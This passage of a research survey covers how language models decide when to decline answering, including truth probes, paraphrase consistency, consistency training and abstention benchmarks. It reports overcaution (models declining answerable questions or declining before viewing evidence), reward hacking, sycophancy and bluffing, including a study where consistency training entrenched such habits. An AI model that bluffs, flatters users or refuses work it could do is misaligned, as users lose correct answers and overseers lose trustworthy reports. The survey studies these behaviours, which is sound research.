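A probe can also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut instead of correctness. If a model's right answers to trivia questions tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts.

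They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's own answers and trained the probe to tell whether that word was appropriate. "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one were labeled agreement, and the other two combinations disagreement. With equal numbers of all four, the probe can't predict the label from length alone or from the added word alone.

The researchers trained these probes on TriviaQA and compared them with ordinary probes, which predict directly whether an answer is right. These are the AUROCs on two datasets that neither kind of probe was trained on.

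| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, four combinations | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The new labels helped in five of the six cases, by about 5 points on average across all six. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as expected if they relied on shortcuts specific to that dataset. But for Qwen, the new probe also did better on TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.62), so shortcuts can't fully explain the Qwen results.

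Two problems make the cause uncertain. The new probes read activations at the added word, while the ordinary probes read them at the end of the answer, so the position changed along with the labels. A non-linear probe can also still use length by combining it with the added word. If right answers tend to be short, then "short and True" and "long and False" both usually mean that the added word correctly labels the answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results show that a probe trained on one dataset can partly transfer, but with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.74, it still ranks many wrong answers above right ones.

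### Familiar names and the default to decline

Probes show what information researchers can read from a model's activations. To learn how the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they steered Gemma.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximation of the model out of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and used it to trace how the model produced particular replies. They then checked the results by altering the same features in the real model.

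When Anthropic researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

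A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined without any intervention.

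In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. A small change to a name could change which feature responded, with a known-name feature responding to "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama.

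This mechanism would make abstention depend on which name the user chooses. If someone asks what David Guetta does for a living, the famous name could suppress the model's default abstention and allow an answer. The default could stay in place if the same question used Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. The model would then abstain too often when people are called by their rarer names and answer too readily when the name is famous, as it did with Karpathy.

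Models do lose facts in this way. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions under different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B called David Guetta a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his alias, Jack Back. In an early test of that model, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs. Across the 13 models, spelling changes did the least harm, while aliases and abbreviations did much more. Sometimes the rarer name worked better. Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II.

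However, the facts weren't stored separately under each name. Accuracy depended on how often that name appeared in the training text, and often also on how often the person appeared under any name. The study measured right and wrong answers, so it shows that retrieval depends on the name, but it doesn't show how often abstention does.

If the model is less likely to retrieve a fact under a pseudonym, it may be right to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which use that attention to pick up facts about it. The same feature may therefore both weaken retrieval and make the model more likely to decline, so declining could reflect a real loss of access to the fact.

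Both accounts are incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues had to add changes about twice as large as the activations. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Michael Jordan question. They report their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A shared source of overconfidence

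Small models seem to use much the same components to state their confidence across subjects. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one and measured how its tendency to give high ratings changed. They selected cases in which that tendency fell sharply and identified the parts of the model responsible.

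Eight of the ten most influential parts of Qwen 2.5 3B were the same on all three sets of questions, as were seven of the ten in Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers disabled parts one at a time, the ones that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some overlap was to be expected, because every test ended with the same request for a number and late layers help to produce any output. But removing the traced connections eliminated about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers in the cases the researchers had selected.

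This could help explain why Xia and colleagues found that verbalised confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. If the same components raise the stated confidence whatever the question, it can be high even when the model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Adjusting these parts greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.57 to 0.02. But a useless score can also have a low calibration error, as score B did in the ten-question example. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell from 0.50 to 0.16, but a model that is right a fifth of the time would also score 0.16 by stating 20% confidence in every answer. The intervention clearly reduced overconfidence, but measuring AUROC before and after would show whether it made confidence more useful for deciding when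 to abstain.

### What is true of models, and what only of probes?

Even a successful probe may be detecting features of the question rather than whether the model knows the answer. If a model usually answers questions about old films correctly and questions about recent ones incorrectly, a probe can predict its success from the film's year alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On his own set of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise.

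By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while transfer collapsed for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B. The reason may be that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had confidently got wrong, but Kazei didn't test this.

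He also pushed Qwen's activations in the direction of refusal. Every reply then began like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. So this direction seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model knows.

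A model also doesn't necessarily use a truth signal that a probe can read. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2 7B along their correctness direction, its error rate on TruthfulQA went from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Ying and colleagues found that specialised directions increased confidence in correct answers, while the general direction made performance slightly worse. The model may therefore make little use of the direction that transfers best.

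The retraining results show that many small and mid-sized models, and at least one with 70 billion parameters, contain readable information about truth in several subjects, and that heavily altering the text usually makes this information harder to read. The interventions show that name recognition affects whether some models decline to answer. The idea that every subject has its own truth signal rests mainly on probes trained on one dataset, and joint training has already produced directions that work across several. If a probe trained on trivia fails on tenancy law, the probe needs other training data, but the model may still be able to tell its good legal answers from its bad ones.

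## What makes a model's stated limits steadier under rewording?

Part of the problem has an almost free remedy. Users choose the words of their questions, but developers choose how to ask for a confidence score, and they can keep that request the same. Stated confidence hardly moved when Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer, but when they reworded the request for confidence, the average standard deviation of a question's scores was 8.7 percentage points instead of about 1.4. (Some of the new requests changed the scale or asked for a phrase instead of a number, so these weren't all pure rewordings.)

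Developers can't fix the user's own words, but they can stop relying on a single wording.

### Asking in several wordings

The system writes paraphrases of the user's question, has the model answer each one separately, and groups the replies by meaning. Its confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and it declines to answer if that share is below a threshold. Here is an invented example with five wordings.

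| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| What's the name of the river in Kilkenny? (the user's) | I don't have that information |
| Which river runs through Kilkenny? | The Nore |
| Kilkenny stands on which river? | The Nore |
| Name the river that flows through Kilkenny. | The Barrow |
| Kilkenny is on a river. Which one? | The Nore |

Three of the five replies agree on "the Nore", so confidence is 60%. The system gives that answer if the threshold is 50% and declines if it is 75%. If it had used only the user's wording, it would have declined at either threshold.

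The 60% confidence depends on how the system counts replies. If it leaves out the reply that declined, confidence is 75%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes other formulas, such as averaging the probability the model gives to the chosen answer under each wording, or subtracting the entropy of the answers from 1. If entropy is scaled so that five different replies give a value of 1, the entropy here is 0.59 and confidence is 41%. Because the formulas give different values for the same replies, a threshold that suits one won't suit another.

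Asking a question in several wordings and following the majority makes a model's decision to answer or decline steadier, because a few unusual replies don't change the majority. Suppose a model answers 70% of all possible wordings of a question and declines the rest. Two users who each ask in one random wording will get different decisions 42% of the time. If the system instead tries five random wordings for each user and follows the majority, they will get different decisions 27% of the time, and with 15 wordings about 10%. Using 15 wordings requires the system to produce the paraphrases and 15 replies for every question.

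### Are paraphrases better than repeats?

With the same effort, a system could ask the user's question 15 times with random sampling turned on. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared the two methods on 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. They also tested their own method, *cross-contextual consistency*, which adds a harmless sentence before the unchanged question. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The method draws 30 replies without such sentences and 30 with them, and gives a higher score the less the distribution of answers changes.

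The table gives the average AUROC for each set of questions.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
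| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On all six sets, paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition and had a higher calibration error. Both did far better than asking the model for its confidence, which was close to chance on every set. Wu and colleagues attribute paraphrasing's weaker results to paraphrases that shift the question's meaning. Another, simpler reason may be that replies to the user's wording are the most direct evidence about the answer to that wording, while paraphrases mix in replies to wordings under which the model may recall more or less.

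The comparison measures how well each score predicts right answers, not how often the decision changes when a user rewords the question, so it doesn't settle which method is steadier. Repeated sampling could have the higher AUROC and still lead to different decisions for two users who word the same question differently, because it samples answers to only one wording.

Added context had the highest AUROC on every set, and on SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for repeated sampling and 0.41 for paraphrasing. The added sentences didn't seem to give answers away, because they left average accuracy on the statistics questions about the same. But the score measures only the shift between the two conditions, so a model that guessed evenly between the Nore and the Barrow in both would get a perfect score for consistency, as would one that always said "the Barrow". Wu and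 colleagues found questions, especially in statistics, on which models were stable and usually wrong.

### A score with three parts

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines paraphrase stability with two other signals:

$$S=1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

where $A$ is the agreement among three repeated answers, $P$ is how far the answers to the original and a paraphrase overlap, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied with the question. The system blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55, so the three signals have to add up to at least 1.35.

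The main test used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 on 50 questions with supplied text, ten of them answerable. The score accepted every answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other and the model should have declined to answer, the score also accepted seven out of ten answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had consistently followed one source, so its answer was stable and matched the text.

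Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. With that instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made the right decision on 98% of the questions, and adding the score did not change this. Adding the score raised GPT-3.5's result from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question.

A second test, of 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supplied text, gave stronger results but counted any answer as a mistake, even a correct one. The score blocked 98% to 100% of the answers, while the instruction alone got GPT-3.5 to decline only 62%. With no text, $C$ is zero, so the other two signals must reach 1.35 out of a possible 2 by themselves. The test therefore shows that the score can stop a model from answering, but it provides little evidence about whether the score separates what a model knows from what it doesn't.

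### Letting the model reword the question first

Putting the paraphrases into a single reply takes less compute. Faghih and colleagues tested this with seven models on a subset of SimpleQA. They told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer or say it didn't know. The last column gives the score with a penalty $L$ of 1.

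| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | −35.2 → −48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | −2.7 → −8.8 |
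| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | −1.9 → −20.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | −45.6 → −72.3 |

Faghih and colleagues report that performance improved for six of the seven models, and the share of right answers did rise for all but GPT-4o. But those six models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, and the increase in wrong answers was usually much larger than the increase in right ones. Only about one in ten of GPT-3.5's extra answers was right, and about one in 23 of Qwen 3 8B's. For most of these models, writing paraphrases seems to have had much the same effect as an instruction to guess.

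GPT-4.1 is the real success, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by 0.2. GPT-4o also scored better, but by declining more. The same prompt widened the stated limits of six models and narrowed those of GPT-4o. The experiment didn't test whether decisions to answer or decline became more consistent across wordings, which would have meant running the new prompt on several wordings of each question.

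### Training for the same answer

*Consistency training* rewards a model for responding similarly to prompts that mean the same thing. Most work on it from 2025 and 2026 measures only answers, so it offers little direct evidence about abstention.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, gave a model each question in 4 to 15 formats and took the answer that more than half of the formats produced. They then trained the model to give that answer under every format, and pulled its less confident predictions towards its more confident ones. The method needs no human labels. On 11 sets of classification questions, the agreement of Qwen 2.5 3B across formats rose by 11.6 percentage points on average, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9. Training on one set raised agreement on another in 64 of 80 pairings. The researchers state that they "do not evaluate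 calibration or abstention".

In the river example, this training would teach the model to say "the Nore" under the wordings where it had said "the Barrow" or declined. This consistency is desirable because the model retrieves the fact better. If "the Barrow" had been the majority answer, the training would have replaced the correct answers with it. Something similar may have happened on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where majority answers were least reliable. Qwen's agreement rose from 85% to 87% while its F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

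*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that search for documents before answering, where some of the inconsistency comes from the search. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, two paraphrases of a question had about a third of their documents in common. Their answers matched 78% of the time, and 89% when every paraphrase got the same documents. The paper's training method rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other paraphrases. This takes a lot of computation, since five paraphrases with six answers each need 720 comparisons per question, but comparing a random sample also works. The researchers added a reward for accuracy when training on short answers. They did not add one for long answers, so a model could get the full reward there by giving every paraphrase the same "I don't know".

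Two other studies also address only the consistency of answers, not of stated limits. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards consistent job and investment advice when the user's gender changes in the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has suggested a wrong answer.

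One exception, *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), measures uncertainty under rewording, though only on multiple-choice questions. The researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a small classifier on its activations, using both original and paraphrased questions. The classifier gives each option a probability, and the system averages these over several paraphrases. Using questions with known answers, the researchers then find the cut-off that would keep the right option in, say, 90% of cases. For a new question, the system returns every option that passes the cut-off. A single option indicates confidence, and several indicate uncertainty.

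The 90% is mathematically guaranteed, but only on average over questions. If users reword their questions and the calibration questions keep their original wording, the guarantee also requires the paraphraser to produce the same spread of paraphrases whichever wording it starts from. Real paraphrasers probably do this only roughly, since casual questions tend to lead to casual paraphrases. In tests on seven sets of questions, the returned options still included the right one about as often as intended. The sets of options were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities, but most of that reduction came from the classifier, and the paraphrases mainly made the results steadier. The main version requires labelled questions and access to the model's activations, so someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't use it.

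### Agreement without knowledge

The easiest way for a model to be consistent is to ignore what it is asked. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be self-consistent but warn that a model may become so conservative that it never contradicts itself. They suggest training on two objectives together:

$$\text{total}=\text{ordinary reward}+\lambda\cdot\text{consistency}$$

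where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. This helps only if the ordinary reward treats abstention sensibly. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the first term favours guessing and the second favours making the same guess every time.

Consistency training can also strengthen a bad habit. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. Training usually reduced reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the task as intended. But it usually increased sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. They also prove that training on the highest-scoring of several replies makes a habit more common when higher-scoring replies are more likely to show it. They didn't test bluffing,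 but the proof would cover it. If a model assigns a higher probability to a fluent guess than to "I don't know", training on its most probable replies should make it bluff more.

Consistency training can also make it less useful to ask a question in several wordings. Asking this way works because a model's answers tend to vary when it doesn't know, and the training removes that variation. Suppose that a model's answers to 100 questions agree across five wordings on 60 of them, and that 50 of those answers are right. After training, they agree on 90 questions and 60 are right. The model is more consistent and is right in all five wordings on more questions, but a system that answers whenever the wordings agree would now be wrong in 33% of its answers, up from 17%.

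To catch this, a tester needs questions with known answers and should measure, before and after training, the error rate among unanimous answers and the share of questions the model declines. For stated confidence, the sensitivity measure of Xia and colleagues, split by whether the answers differ in correctness, would show whether the score still falls when a right answer becomes a wrong one. Calibration error wouldn't be enough, because it can improve while confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three ways of training models to state their confidence cut calibration error from about 25% to between 8% and 14%. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Calibration error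 fell because the models' confidence had moved closer to their average accuracy.

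## How evenly do released models abstain across subjects, question types and languages?

A model could make the same decision for every wording of a question and still decline to answer far too rarely in one subject and far too often in another. Paraphrase tests can't reveal this, because they compare only different wordings of the same question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of question, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer.

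### Six reasons not to answer

The researchers shortlisted 82 datasets and kept suitable ones where abstaining is the right reply to at least some questions. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six scenarios. The examples in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer | What was the first joke ever told? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Ireland leave the European Union? |
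| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the top-ranked tennis player today? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is Cork a better city than Galway? |
| Underspecified context | The facts supplied leave out something essential | A tank loses 5 litres an hour. When will it be empty? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | How do I get to Newcastle? |

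Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the maths and science sets themselves. They took problems that give some context before the final question, kept the originals, and added copies with the context deleted. "A bus leaves Cork with 40 passengers and 12 get off in Mallow. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A model that solves the original and also gives a number for the copy can do the arithmetic but hasn't noticed that information is missing. Real questions usually leave out less. In the paper's example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

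A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The definition was broad, so a reply with caveats or a partial answer could count. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. However, the version of its prompt that *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces includes the label for whether the model should abstain. When a reply is ambiguous, this may bias the judge towards the classification that matches the label, which would make models look better than they are.

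### From near-perfect to near-zero

The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on Known Unknowns, a set of questions that nobody can answer, to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. That gap is far too wide to be explained by judging errors, though they could account for small differences between models.

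GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat GPT-4o on at least two datasets, including one of false-premise questions, but not in general. Size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall as the version with 8 billion.

The averages depend on the mix of questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which ran the benchmark on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, counts thirteen of the benchmark's parts under underspecified context, so a plain average over the parts gives that scenario a lot of weight. The paper also notes that the benchmark classes every question as either answerable or unanswerable. If a model declines an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, this counts as a mistake, even though declining may have been the best decision.

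### What each stage of training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models published at each stage of training, to find out where abstention comes from. All the copies start from the same Llama 3.1 model, which had only learned to predict text. The first stage trains it on example replies, and the second on pairs of replies in which one is preferred. The third rewards it for correct answers on tasks that a program can check, mainly mathematics and following precise instructions.

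The first two stages improved both recall and accuracy in most scenarios. The exception was underspecified context, where recall fell sharply during the first stage. The researchers suspect that too few of the example replies respond to prompts with missing context. The third stage then lowered recall. Rewarding a model for reaching a checkable answer does little to train it to point out that a problem can't be solved. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it by changing the rewards.

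The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were made from ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, abstention was 24% lower in the reasoning models than in the originals. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means 24 percentage points or 24% of the original rate. A recall of 60% would fall to 36% on the first reading and about 46% on the second. The drop also occurred in maths and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on the answerable problems but worse at declining the unanswerable ones, and it often made up the missing information.

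Longer reasoning didn't help models abstain. When the researchers raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Counting that doubt as abstention would raise recall but lower *precision*, the share of abstentions that are justified, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

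The check of the judge's accuracy used replies from two non-reasoning models, so its accuracy on replies from reasoning models is less certain. Two pairs of models also provide only limited evidence about reasoning training in general.

Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a *system prompt*, the instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Their prompt described when not to answer, and it raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, which they take to be an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if the models had been unable to recognise unanswerable questions, the prompt should have made them decline answerable ones just as readily. Part of the original problem was probably the decision rule, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

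Precision can stay almost the same while over-abstention rises. Suppose a model sees 50 unanswerable and 50 answerable questions, and declines 25 of the unanswerable ones and 2 of the answerable ones. Its precision is 93%. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 45 and 4, precision only falls to 92%, but the model declines twice as many answerable questions.

### Facts from six subjects

Most of AbstentionBench tests whether a model notices something wrong with a question. Testing whether it notices a gap in its own knowledge requires questions that have answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used 6,000 such questions in *AA-Omniscience*, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They told models in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

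The main score is

$$100\cdot\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

which is the decision rule from earlier with a penalty $L$ of 1 for a wrong answer. Partly correct answers and abstentions earn nothing. A model that declined everything would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The score combines knowledge with abstention, so a model can lead in law by answering more legal questions correctly or by declining those it would get wrong. These results therefore don't show that self-knowledge varies by subject.

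Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get fully right. It distinguishes quite well between models with similar knowledge. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. However, the rate is a poor measure of whether a model should have answered. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should answer them all if $L$ is 1. It would get about 20 wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

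### Have newer models become more even?

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and keeps a public leaderboard for this test. The leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, later added GPT-5.5 and then Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is first in the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting each model's score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, which gives an approximate hallucination rate.

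| Model | Right | Score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But when it doesn't get a question right, it still answers wrongly more often than it abstains. Most of the improvement therefore comes from greater knowledge. Its guesses may also be more likely to be right, since about 87% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

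Two of Google's current models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it probably knows few of the answers, so it must keep its rate low mainly by declining to answer. The difference between 4% for Gemini 4 and 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 shows that leading models still report the limits of their knowledge very differently.

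It is harder to tell whether any one model has become more even across subjects. Artificial Analysis colours each model's score in a subject by how it compares with other models' scores, so a model can be the best in law and still make more mistakes there than in health. Outsiders can't easily check this because only a tenth of the original questions are public, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small for results by subject.

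A new version of a model can also abstain at a different rate without improving its net score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out, which would be a loss for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than an abstention.

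*EarthRecord* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on question types. It tests AI agents that answer questions about land use from four decades of satellite images. Every question allows the answer "insufficient evidence", which is correct for 12 of them. Each model tried every question three times, making 36 attempts at those 12. Ten models correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

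This looks much better than the AbstentionBench results, but the tests aren't comparable. The agents always had an explicit way to decline, which the models in the main AbstentionBench tests did not have. Also, 12 questions on one subject is a small sample.

The same models also differed widely on questions that did have answers. The table below shows their results on 41 questions that required the agent to recognise something on a map. The last two columns give the score per hundred attempts, each with a different penalty for a wrong answer.

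| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 51 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 47 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 46 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 24 | 14 |

GPT-6 Astra declined to answer seven times as often as GPT-6 Sol, but it scores higher if each wrong answer cancels out more than about 1.6 right ones. GPT-6.1 Terra's caution is harder to justify, because it declined more often than GPT-6.1 Sol and was less accurate when it answered.

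Models also sometimes declined too early, when they had little basis for reporting that the evidence was insufficient. Across all the recognition questions, the three models that declined most often usually did so without viewing an image, after two or three tool calls. When they answered, they typically made five to ten. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of the recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. This shows that the evidence for those 12 was sufficient, though GPT-6 Astra might have read it less well.

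These newer results don't show that models now abstain more evenly. Most of the models in *EarthRecord* recognise questions with insufficient evidence when they have an explicit way to decline, but Haiku 5.5, Qwen 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Luna also declined questions they could have answered by calculation.

### The same question in another language

AA-Omniscience is in English only, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone could ask in Irish which river runs through Kilkenny ("Cén abhainn a ritheann trí Chill Chainnigh?"). A model that has read about the Nore mainly in English may be less likely to retrieve the name. If so, it should be more ready to decline. A model that abstained equally often in both languages could be overconfident in Irish.

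Google built its ECLeKTic dataset to create this situation. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the model on these questions in 12 languages.

If a model is unsure more often on some kinds of questions than on others, it may know fewer of the answers to them and be no better at recognising its limits. A tester therefore also has to check how often the model is right when it answers.

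An average over 12 languages can't show whether a model is overconfident in some of them or makes different decisions about the same fact in two of them. Haller and colleagues' probes did worse on French and Spanish translations, which gives some reason to expect differences between languages, but the probes were applied to supplied text rather than the models' own answers. How well current models recognise their limits in different languages is still largely unmeasured.

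### Is there one ability to measure?

Different kinds of abstention often don't rise and fall together in AbstentionBench, so a single score for abstention can be misleading. The first stage of Tülu training improved abstention recall in most scenarios but lowered it for questions with missing context. Higher accuracy was associated with better abstention on the school maths problems but worse abstention on FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time. One possible reason is that skill at arithmetic helps a model detect a missing number, while clear recall of last year's champion may make a model more likely to name that person when asked for the current one.

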